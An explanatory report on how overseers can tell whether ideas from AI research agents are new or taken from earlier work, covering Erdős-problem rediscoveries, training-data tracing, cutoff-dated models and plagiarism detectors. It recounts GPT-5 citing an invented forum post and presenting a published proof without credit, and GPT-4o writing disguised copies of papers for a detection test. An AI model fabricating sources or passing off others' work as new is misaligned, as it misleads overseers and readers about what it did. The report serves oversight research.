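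### Solved problems that were listed as open

Matching a result to earlier work is easier in mathematics, because the statement of a problem determines what counts as a solution. The best-documented cases involve the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them in scattered papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

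In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

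*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a report with Weil among its authors, presents the episode as a literature search in which GPT-5 located the papers. This contradicts the columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own. The search was difficult. One solution was in a brief side comment between two theorems and relied on an earlier paper in German. Another followed from a paper that addresses a more general question and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The model had supplied the sources, and a company executive left them out. An overseer who reads only the announcement of a result can also be misled by this kind of error.

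The same report contains a better example of a model presenting an existing idea as its own. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how many parity checks (odd-or-even tests) a certain kind of error-correcting code needs for a network of *n* points. The code has to avoid every pattern that comes from a clique, a group of points in the network that are all joined to each other.

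An easy argument shows that about *n* checks are enough. GPT-5 at first gave faulty proofs and an invented forum post to support the claim that this many were necessary. When challenged, it produced a correct and elegant proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs only that many, and believed they had settled a question they had been curious about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, including the exact proof that GPT-5 had produced.

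Afterwards somebody asked a fresh session of GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper. So a model of the same family could find the source, but only when asked for existing knowledge rather than a proof. Bubeck and colleagues published the episode as a warning and urged others to take special care with attribution.

An audit by Google DeepMind gives something closer to a rate. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. An automatic checker passed 212 of its answers as possibly correct, and human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

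| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but only for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and the agent had found a published solution | 5 |
| Correct by the agent's own argument, but people later found a published solution | 4 |
| Correct by the agent's own argument, and apparently new | 4 |

The agent produced eight correct solutions of its own, not counting five problems where it pointed to existing literature, and four of the eight were already known. Two of the four new ones solve only part of a problem. The count of new solutions was once nine, and Feng and colleagues attribute every reduction to issues with the literature, not to mathematical errors. Establishing what was already known took them longer than any other step. They call even the final count an upper bound on novelty.

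The researchers also read the agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken the four old solutions directly from the papers. It might still have absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". But the overlap with these sources was easy to miss even without any disguise. One problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records this case. An offhand remark from 1981 answered another problem, though its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem.

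Half is a high figure because the problems the agent resolved were easy. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Someone has probably already solved a problem that easy without considering the solution important. An AAR working on a well-studied failure may also repeat existing work often, because earlier researchers have had years to try the easy ideas.

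Hobbyists have also mistaken existing results for new ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced on Christmas morning 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price had learned that the model made little progress when told the answer was unknown, so their prompts made the problem sound easier than it was. This may have helped the model find a proof, but it did not prompt it to check whether one already existed. Aletheia, working on the same problem that month, had found the existing solution in the literature.

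*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, covers results on Erdős problems that AI reached with little human help and no relevant literature known beforehand. People later found comparable earlier work for about 25 of these results, roughly three in ten, and have found none for about 60. Comparable work need not contain the same argument, so some of the 25 may be partly new. The count of 60 also falls whenever someone finds comparable earlier work for another result. The DeepMind audit has already changed in this way, since the survey lists five new solutions and eight old ones from it, while the audit's current version lists four new and nine old.

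Later systems have also produced clearly new mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 claim about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that, according to Quanta Magazine, no one had successfully applied to the problem before.

Some results fall between that proof and the rediscoveries because they are new but their methods are not. Barreto and Price's next success, Problem 728, has no known earlier solution. But Barreto, who is also a co-author of the DeepMind audit, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier human arguments. It appears to draw on work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Mathematicians can count such a proof as progress because it settles an open question. In alignment research, the method is often the whole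 contribution, so a paper that borrowed as much would contain much less that is new.

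## Where does a model's idea come from, and can its training data show it?

A reader can compare Pomerance's work with the proof of Problem 728 and judge how much they have in common, but the comparison doesn't show how his arguments reached the model's output. The model may have learned them in training, derived them independently, or assembled them from textbooks that use similar steps, and the proof would look much the same in each case.

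### Training keeps the idea and loses the source

A language model learns by predicting text. For each passage in the training data, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word. It then slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual word becomes more probable. If g₁ is the change after the first batch of text, g₂ the change after the second and so on up to the last batch T, then

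final weights = starting weights + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

A model's weights hold only the total of the changes made by all its training documents. Many different collections of documents could produce nearly the same total, just as many different shopping baskets cost $100, so nobody can simply work backwards from the weights to the documents.

Models sometimes credit a source correctly because they can learn citations from their training text. If hundreds of papers mention a method and its inventor in the same sentence, a model will usually name the inventor when asked. But this is knowledge about the literature, and it doesn't record where the model's own output came from. Hardly anyone cites the workshop paper on "paraphrase spread", so a model could learn the procedure without learning who proposed it. Even when a model has learned the name, it may not give it unless the prompt calls for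 it, as when GPT-5 gave Alon's proof without naming him.

### People who mistake a memory for a new idea

Psychologists can produce cryptomnesia in the laboratory. In a 1989 study, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four people take turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes or four-legged animals, until each person had given four examples per category. Each person then tried to write down their own examples, and then four more per category that nobody had mentioned. According to a book passage quoted by The Marginalian (2014), 75% of the participants listed at least one of somebody else's examples as their own, and 70% offered at least one old example as new. They rarely repeated their own examples. The psychologist Adam Grant, in an article excerpted in SMU's *Wall Street Journal* post, adds that participants usually borrowed from whoever had spoken just before them.

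Those percentages count everyone who made even one error. Errors occurred in only 3% to 9% of cases, according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The two sets of figures are compatible because a person who gives 16 answers, each with an 8% chance of being somebody else's, has a 74% chance of making at least one error.

Some of the errors may not have been sincere, because Brown and Murphy made people fill in every blank. Participants who had run out of memories may have written down examples they knew were not theirs. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, let people leave blanks, and the errors still occurred. When participants were also asked to recall a partner's ideas, they credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's ideas as their own. So the errors seem to come from poor memory for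 sources rather than a wish for credit.

People are much more likely to mistake someone else's idea for their own after working on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked groups to think of new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe, then had each person write down improvements to some of the group's ideas. A week later, participants wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas from the set they had not worked on, and about 1.36 from each equally large set they had improved. In earlier experiments that Perfect and Stark cite, improving an idea twice raised the number of false claims up to 13 times, and paying people to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect. The most plausible explanation, according to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), is that people infer where a memory came from instead of recalling its source directly,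 and that improving an idea leaves traces in memory similar to those left by inventing one.

Cryptomnesia in people is an imperfect comparison for language models, for three reasons. People usually remember where an idea came from, and cryptomnesia happens when that memory fails, but a language model's weights contain no system for tracking sources. Brown and Murphy could score every answer because they knew who had said what, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what a model took from which document. Finally, human disputes about priority often depend on who had access to what, because a person can read only a limited amount. A model trained on much of the published literature has had access to almost everything in it, so showing that it could have seen a paper proves very little.

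The comparison works better for the notes that an AAR carries from one session to the next. Suppose one session reads about a published method and writes the idea into the notes file without the reference. The next session improves the idea and writes it up, with nothing in the notes to show that it came from outside the project.

### Can anyone test a claim that a model reasoned?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel thinks nobody can currently tell whether a language model's idea is new or comes from its training data. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes two accounts of how language models produce science: either they reason their way to new knowledge, or they retrieve other people's work and present it without credit. The same lemma supports either account, depending on whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, and the big commercial developers keep that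 data closed.

Besides the closed data, Mossel objects that developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. He adds that scientists who announce a discovery seldom publish the conversation behind it, so readers can't tell how much of the idea was in the prompts. They seldom publish the failed attempts either. Mossel cites the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, and concludes that claims of machine reasoning don't currently meet it.

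Mossel also explains how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone stating a falsehood. Models are usually careful not to call a result their own discovery. When a user asks whether the result is new, the model says it searched and found nothing, and the user then announces it as new. The misattribution, he says, is "laundered through the user". An AAR that writes its own papers could do the same without a human, if one agent reports that its search found nothing and another writes "novel" in the abstract.

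Mossel wants four things made public whenever someone credits a discovery to an AI system:

| Disclosure | What it contains | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm (T) | The exact code used to train the model | Repeating the training |
| Training data (D) | The full dataset, indexed and searchable | Looking for the result among the documents |
| AI algorithm (A) | The model's architecture and weights | Running the same model again, unaffected by updates |
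| Interaction transcript (P) | Every prompt and response that led to the discovery | Separating the human contribution from the model's |

He considers the data the most important of these and the transcript the easiest to provide. A single chat's transcript may not be enough, because many models carry summaries from one chat to the next. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the general secrecy, since IBM has released their data, training procedure and weights.

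Mossel is right that outsiders often can't tell whether a closed model worked out a result or remembered it, but he overstates the consequences. An earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that a result is *new*, even without the training data. The claim about Problem 333 was refuted this way within hours.

For famous problems, even that claim needs less proof than he demands. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results that AI models contributed to while that research was under way: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a construction in which a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down in finite time. Mathematicians had looked for such results for decades, so it is very unlikely that a training set contained complete solutions nobody had noticed, though it surely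 contained some of the ingredients. We can't assume the same about an AAR's method for reducing sycophancy, because few people would have noticed if a workshop paper had described it years ago.

Some of Mossel's evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. He points out that researchers used standard search methods to find some of the matrix multiplication algorithms credited to DeepMind's AlphaTensor. This suggests that the algorithms were easier to find than people had thought, not that AlphaTensor copied them. He also bases his claim that models reproduce ideas without credit partly on experiments in which they reproduced text word for word. He expects the same to hold for ideas, and it may well, but text is much easier to match than ideas are, as the tools for tracing output to training data show.

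### Searching the training data for matching text

The most direct test is to search the training data for the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The tool takes a passage the model wrote and lists training documents that contain parts of it verbatim.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a passage that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents with a standard formula for keyword search. It searches using a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that begins there. Each step of a lookup halves the number of entries left to check, so searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps.

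The method depends on exact wording, so it misses reworded ideas. Suppose the AAR's paper says "pose each question in thirty phrasings and flag high variance across the responses", and the workshop paper says "reword every item repeatedly; a large dispersion of replies signals unreliability". These describe the same procedure but share no two consecutive words. Mossel argues that a discovery may be in the training data in a different formulation or language, and would then be hard to find even with full access to the data.

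Renaming the variables and functions in computer code can make this kind of matching unreliable. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) used OLMoTrace to look for the sources of snippets that had been renamed this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed label. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments, which occur in many unrelated files.

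Renaming "adjacency matrix" to "resonance graph" in a research paper keeps OLMoTrace from finding a verbatim match for the term, and such a paper usually changes everything around the name as well. So an empty result is strong evidence that the model did not copy a passage, but it is almost no evidence of where the idea came from. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but the model could have reached the same sentence some other way, especially if the sentence is common.

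The other obstacle is access to the training data. The AARs in the experiments by Chen and colleagues run on Claude, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's training data. An overseer inside the company could in principle search it, but an outside evaluator would have to trust the company's report of the result.

### Influence functions

A better test would ignore the wording and measure the document's effect on the model. Suppose the model were retrained from scratch without the workshop paper. If the new model were much less likely to come up with "resonance auditing", the idea probably came from the paper. Retraining for every suspect document would cost far too much, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the result of such retraining from the existing model.

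The inputs are the model's weights, the output in question and the training documents. For each document, the method returns a score:

influence of document *z* on output *y* = g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here g_z is the direction in which moving the weights makes the document more probable, and g_y is the same for the output. If the two directions agree, training on the document also made the output more likely, and the score is high. The matrix H measures how sharply the model's error on the whole training set rises as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the error rises sharply. H has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would need a matrix with about 170 billion billion entries. All practical versions of the method therefore approximate H.

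Influence functions could in principle connect a method to a source in different words or in another language, which OLMoTrace cannot do, but so far they have been tested on much simpler problems. *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated several versions of the technique on grammatical constructions, using small models with the architecture of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) and between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of training text. Each model was trained only once, although influence scores vary with the random choices made in training. The scores also covered only a sample of the training data. This does little harm in a study of grammar, where thousands of sentences use the same construction, but a sample could easily leave out the one obscure workshop paper that a method came from.

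Checking the scores takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, validated its results by retraining models, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics processor. Software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) is designed to make attribution practical for large language models, but the calculation still requires the weights and the training data.

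Even an accurate influence score may not show an overseer where an idea came from. If twenty papers describe the same method, removing any one has almost no effect, so each scores low even though the idea came from all twenty. Influence functions are therefore most promising, at least in theory, for an idea with a single source. They would help less with an idea that had spread through the literature under several names, which is a common reason people lose track of who first proposed a useful method.

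### Models that cannot have read the answer

A third approach avoids tracing by using a model whose training data ends before a discovery, so the model cannot have copied the discovery from that data. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. This kind of test requires a dated collection of text and a problem that people of the time faced. Researchers then compare the model's answer with what scientists later found.

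Early attempts have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. Given the observations behind the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but most of its answers only imitated the physics writing of the period. It didn't arrive at relativity even when its developer gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to the theory. Because the model is small and trained on old books, its failures are weak evidence about what the strongest current models can originate, and they matter less than the difficulties of running the test.

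The main difficulty is that later text can leak into the training data. Old documents can carry the wrong date, and digitisation can mix newer text into them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931, and proposed testing it on later inventions such as Sikorsky's helicopter and Turing's theoretical computer. They described such models as "contamination-free by construction", but Zhang reports that Levine's team found their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly.

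Researchers have tried to detect leaks by measuring surprisal, or how improbable a model rates a text, on descriptions of dated events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that surprisal began to rise around each model's cut-off, as expected if no later text had leaked in. It also tested the models with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about a later event points to a leak, but a wrong answer does not rule one out, because a model may fail to recall something in its training data. A rise in surprisal is also weaker evidence of a clean cut-off than it appears. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which built a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, found the same kind of rise in older-text models whose data did not stop there, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

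A test for alignment research would need a much later cut-off, since most of the field's literature is recent. *SciTBERT* (2026) shows that yearly cut-offs are feasible. It is a family of models trained from scratch on scientific and technical text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. Each model's vocabulary also comes only from text of that year or earlier, which keeps out terms coined later. But these models fill in missing words and do not write proposals, so they could not replace an AAR.

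Most researchers instead take an existing model and use problems from after its training. Mossel suggests comparing how models do on older and newer knowledge. *InquiTree* (2026) did something similar with a pool of 30 papers and found that agents struggled with the ones published after their models' cut-offs. But developers' stated cut-offs are hard to verify. As a small check, *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten papers from 2026 and asked what the papers said. None of the 50 answers described a paper as known work. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that can't describe a paper from its title may still have absorbed the idea from a draft, a talk or a blog post.

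Uzunoglu and colleagues went further and asked which feature of training data lets a model produce statements that are not in it. Their theory centres on "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in the data. Suppose 1,000 documents state one fact each, and 200 of those facts occur only once. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate implies that the next document has about a 20% chance of stating a fact that the first 1,000 did not. If a model's probabilities match the data, about 20% of its output should then be statements that are not in the data. Some of these will be true, and so count as discoveries, and the rest will be hallucinations. If the plausible ones have an average probability γ of being true, the model makes γ / (1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination among them. That is one discovery per hallucination if γ is 0.5, and one for every nine hallucinations if γ is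 0.1.

They tested this by training open models to propose chemical formulas with certain properties and DNA changes with a certain effect. The right answers came from data published after the models' cut-offs. Models trained on more monofacts recovered more of these answers. So a model can produce correct results that it has not read, and this ability depends on the make-up of the whole training set, not on any one document. But the theory treats every paraphrase of a statement as the same statement. Paraphrases of a chemical formula are simple to identify, but the overseer is already struggling to decide whether two descriptions of an alignment method are paraphrases.

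Some tests change the problem instead of the date. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known discoveries into puzzles without their technical terms, to see whether models can rebuild the solution. But a model that succeeds may have learned the solution in training and recognised it without the terms. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a cleaner design, in which researchers invent a world with hidden laws that no paper can contain and ask the model to find them. The general style of the solution may still be familiar to the model, as it may be to a human scientist.

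All of these tests measure what a kind of model can do. They do not show where a particular idea came from, though a date can rule out a particular source. If the workshop paper had appeared six months after the model's training data ended, and the model had no other access to it, the match would be either an independent rediscovery or the result of an earlier source that both had used. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, dates ruled out the 2026 papers as sources for the two older models that matched them. Dates will rarely rule out the likely sources for an AAR working on a well-known failure, since most of those sources are older than its model.

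### What the agent read

A training cutoff can't rule out that an agent with web access took an idea from a later paper. Even if its model's training ended in 2025, the agent can read a paper posted today, and the AARs of Chen and colleagues search the web in every cycle. Restricting the search to older papers helps only if the restriction works and none of the permitted pages describe newer work.

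Web access has one advantage for the overseer, which is that the agent's reading can be logged. Training leaves no usable record of what a model took from which document, but a search goes through software that can record every query, every result and every page the agent opened. Suppose the log shows that the AAR opened the "paraphrase spread" paper an hour before it first proposed "resonance auditing", and the paper is missing from the references. That is far better evidence than any of the tests on training data could provide. The log also narrows the source search, because the overseer can begin with the few dozen papers that the agent opened and did not cite, rather than with millions. Mossel warns that the reference list of a system with search access may omit some of the sources of its text, and the obvious check is to compare the list with the log.

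The log has to cover everything that contributed to the idea, though. Chen and colleagues' AARs start from a survey that other agents wrote, so an AAR could take a method from the survey without ever opening the original paper. Its log would show only that it had read the survey. The overseer would also need the survey writers' logs and the notes from every earlier session. A log that lists only opened pages would also miss a central idea that the AAR read in a search result's two-line summary. Even a complete log cannot rule out that the model learned the idea in training.

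## Can software find the source of a reworded idea?

If an AAR learned an idea in training, its log will not contain the source, so the overseer must search the literature. No program can closely compare a new paper with each of the millions that exist. Plagiarism software therefore uses a fast, crude method to pick perhaps a hundred candidates, then a slower one to compare them with the suspicious text, as Meuschke, Stange and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving Academic Plagiarism Detection for STEM Documents by Analyzing Mathematical Content*.

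Methods differ mainly in what they compare. The example is again the two sentences that OLMoTrace would fail to match. The AAR's paper has "pose each question in thirty phrasings and flag high variance across the responses", and the workshop paper has "reword every item repeatedly; a large dispersion of replies signals unreliability".

### Comparing words and meaning

Text-matching programs split a document into short overlapping strings, such as three words or sixteen characters, and look for the same strings elsewhere. Like OLMoTrace, they find no match between the two sentences. *Citation-Based Plagiarism Detection* (Gipp, Meuschke and Breitinger, 2014) describes a 2010 test of 26 publicly available systems that already showed this weakness. Only Turnitin partly recognised a translated text, and only because the translation kept several unusual place names. Debora Weber-Wulff, who organised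 such tests, wrote that these systems "find copies, not plagiarism". *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a thesis, reports that Turnitin and its competitor PlagScan miss more plagiarism as the share of reworded text rises.

BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, does not need shared phrases. It scores each document by the individual words it has in common with the query:

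score = sum over the query's words of ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)) × f(k + 1) / (f + kL)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word occurs in the document. L is 1 for a document of average length and more for a longer one, and k is a constant, often 1.2. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. Among 100,000 papers, a word that occurs in ten has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in half has a weight of 0.7. The second factor limits the effect of repetition, since it cannot exceed k + 1, which is 2.2 when k is 1.2.

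The two example sentences share no words, so BM25 scores the pair at zero. But a whole paper has thousands of words, and if a few rare terms remain after the rewording, BM25 can rank the source above almost everything else in the collection.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. A program compares two texts by measuring the angle between their embeddings, and a small angle means similar content, even if the texts have no words in common. The two sentences would probably score as similar. But so would "put each question to thirty people and flag high variance across their responses", which describes a different method because it measures disagreement among people instead of one model's inconsistency. Embeddings are good at finding papers on the same subject, but most of those papers are not copies of each other.

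### Comparing citations and formulas

Someone who rewrites every sentence of a paper may still leave its references in place. In 2011, Gipp and Meuschke proposed detecting plagiarism by comparing citations instead of words. Suppose the workshop paper cites works A, B and C in that order, and the AAR's paper cites A, B, D and C. One measure, bibliographic coupling, divides the number of shared references by the number of distinct references across both papers, which gives 3/4. Another, the longest common citation sequence, finds the longest series of citations that appear in the same order in both papers, allowing gaps. Here that is A, B, C, or three of the AAR's four citations. A third measure looks for unbroken runs of shared citations, such as A, B.

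Gipp and colleagues tested these citation measures on 185,170 biomedical articles. The articles form about 17 billion pairs, but the program could skip every pair without a shared reference. Judged against volunteers' assessments, the citation measures ranked suspicious pairs better than two text matchers did when the copying was heavily disguised. Text matching was still better for plain copying, according to *Plagiarism Detection* (2016), a survey of the field.

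Meuschke and colleagues also compared formulas, using the symbols that stand for quantities and the order in which they occur. They put ten papers that journals had retracted for plagiarism, along with their sources, in a collection of 102,524 documents. Each method listed 100 candidate sources for each retracted paper. Citation matching and text matching each found nine of the ten sources, and formula matching found seven. The methods failed on different papers, so their combined lists included all ten sources. Retracted papers are an easy test for text matching, though, because people usually notice copied text.

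In one of the ten cases, searches by citation and by formula both found the source, and one formula measure ranked it first. But in the comparison, no measure scored the pair high enough to count as suspicious.

In the same project, Meuschke and colleagues found a previously unknown case that resembles disguised derivative work. A paper on black hole entropy followed an earlier paper's argument, its sequence of formulas and several of its citations, and reached a minor generalisation. The later paper cited other work by the same author but not the paper it resembled. When they contacted the earlier author, he called it plagiarism. Similarities in text, formulas and citations together covered about 80% of the later paper, and no single method found all of them.

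These methods work partly because people who plagiarise tend to copy a source's references instead of finding their own. An AAR that learned an idea in training may have no reference list to copy, and two papers can both cite the field's best-known work without having much else in common. Formulas can also use different symbols for the same mathematics, for example if the workshop paper writes an average as *m* and the AAR writes it as μ. The documents in Meuschke and colleagues' collection averaged about 1,500 symbols each, enough for a pattern to survive some renaming, but a paper on "resonance auditing" might contain only a dozen.

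### A test on 480 deliberate copies

Gupta and Pruthi's experts confirmed only 12 cases of reuse, too few to test detection software properly, so Gupta and Pruthi created more. They chose 40 papers on each of 12 topics and had GPT-4o write a research proposal that was a disguised copy of each paper, 480 in total (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused). They gave GPT-4o each paper's title and abstract and told it to keep the method but change the terminology, keywords and motivation.

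Both models then tried to recognise the copies under three conditions:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

In the middle condition, the model wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers, and revised them over up to five rounds. It then compared the proposal with the papers it found. GPT-4o's advantage when working from memory probably comes from having written the copies itself.

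The gap between the first two rows shows why source search is the bottleneck. If Claude recognises a source in its search results as reliably as one it is given, its 51.3% implies that its searches found the source about 58% of the time. Perfect search would then raise its total from 51% to 89%, while perfect comparison would raise it only to 58%. For GPT-4o, perfect search would raise the total from 69% to 89%, and perfect comparison to 77%.

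Software was already worse at searching for sources than at comparing texts before language models could write papers. Meuschke and colleagues report that the best search program in competitions from 2012 to 2015 found 65% of the sources. The best comparison method they knew of found 80% of passages paraphrased by hand.

Gupta and Pruthi also submitted 36 of the copies to two existing tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, and neither caught any. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, since it matches text and the copies had new wording. OpenScholar's failure is more worrying because it searches 45 million papers with both embeddings and keywords, although it is a research assistant and wasn't designed to detect plagiarism. For the confirmed cases from the expert study, OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers per document and included the true source only once.

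Gupta and Pruthi nevertheless recommended OpenScholar to their human experts as "sometimes quite useful", and told them to enter a summary of the proposed method. In the test on the confirmed cases, they gave OpenScholar the title, problem statement and motivation as well as the method. A query about the method alone might work better, because the other parts mostly describe the topic, but they did not compare the two.

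The 480 copies were easier to catch than real cases would be. Each came from a single paper, and some kept telltale details. One copied LongRecipe, a technique for training models to handle longer texts. GPT-4o renamed the technique "Contextual Horizons" and changed "impactful token analysis" to "dynamic sequence simulation". But the copy kept the original's claim of extending the maximum text length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, with 85% less computing, in one day on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Claude cited the matching numbers when it identified the source. An AAR that runs its own experiments would report different numbers.

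### Tests that leave out false alarms

All 480 proposals were copies, so the percentages measure recall but not the false-alarm rate, and a program that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%.

The missing false-alarm rate could decide whether a detector is usable. Suppose 240 of 1,000 AAR papers are derivative, and a detector catches 68.5% of them, or 164. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 15 of the 760 original papers, and most of its flags are correct. If the rate is 20%, it flags 152 original papers, and nearly half of its flags are wrong.

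Searching real collections can produce many false alarms. Meuschke and colleagues compared all 102,524 documents with their candidates and read the ten pairs with the most similar formulas. They found two known cases of plagiarism and the black hole paper. Five other pairs were legitimate reuse, in which the later paper cited the earlier one but the software missed the citation. The last two pairs merely used the same few letters many times.

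PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, included a check for false alarms in 2025. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which each competing program compared two papers. In most pairs, a language model had reworded paragraphs from the first paper and inserted them into the second. In about a fifth, a model had reworded some of the second paper's own paragraphs, and the correct answer was that nothing came from the first.

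The best embedding method found about 80% of the plagiarised text, but only about half of what it flagged was plagiarised. A word-overlap program from 2012 found at most 8%. Two other embedding methods flagged the reworded genuine paragraphs more often than the plagiarised ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect this happened because they had deliberately paired papers on similar subjects. An overseer would face the same difficulty, since a search returns only candidates on similar subjects.

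The methods also did badly on other material, the texts from the 2012 competition. The best embedding method's recall fell by almost half, and none of the three competing programs that could run on those texts found more than 10% of the plagiarism. A detector tuned on one kind of writing may therefore need new tests before anyone relies on it for alignment papers.

The organisers included reworded genuine paragraphs partly to discourage programs that just detect AI-written text, a task for which PAN runs a separate competition. Everything an AAR writes is AI-written, so such a detector would flag its original papers along with the derivative ones. These detectors also rely heavily on wording. In *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) trained classifiers to tell human research ideas from AI ones, and performance fell by an average of 25.4% over five rounds of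 paraphrasing.

### Finding sources among 100,000 papers

The 2026 competition tested source search by asking programs to find all the sources of 200 papers in a collection of 100,000. Language models had made the 200 papers, each by merging two to four real ones. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model first merged the abstracts of two papers on related subjects and cut the result to about a third of its length, so that it read like one study and not a survey. The model then wrote a full paper from this abstract and the source material. To add a third or fourth source, the software merged the new source with the paper it had just produced.

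A search program returns a ranked list, so its score depends on how far down the list one looks. *Recall at N* is the share of a paper's true sources that are among the first N results. The *reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first true source, and averaging it over all papers gives the *mean reciprocal rank*. For two imaginary papers, the calculation looks like this:

| Positions of the true sources | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Reciprocal rank |
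|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 60 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 15 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Mean | 0.583 | 1 | 0.625 |

A high mean reciprocal rank shows only that a program tends to find one source quickly, and the program may still miss the others. Recall is more useful to an overseer who needs to know every paper that an idea draws on.

These are some of the competition's results:

| Method | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Mean reciprocal rank |
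|---|---|---|---|
| Best team (JLP) | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 |
| BM25 alone | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 |
| Embeddings alone | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 |
| Matching numbers alone | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 |

The winning team searched with one sentence at a time, using both BM25 and embeddings, and combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages or the whole document. A plausible reason is that a paper merged from three sources does not closely resemble any of them, but one of its sentences may come almost entirely from one source. Most other teams often found the source the model had added last but missed the first two.

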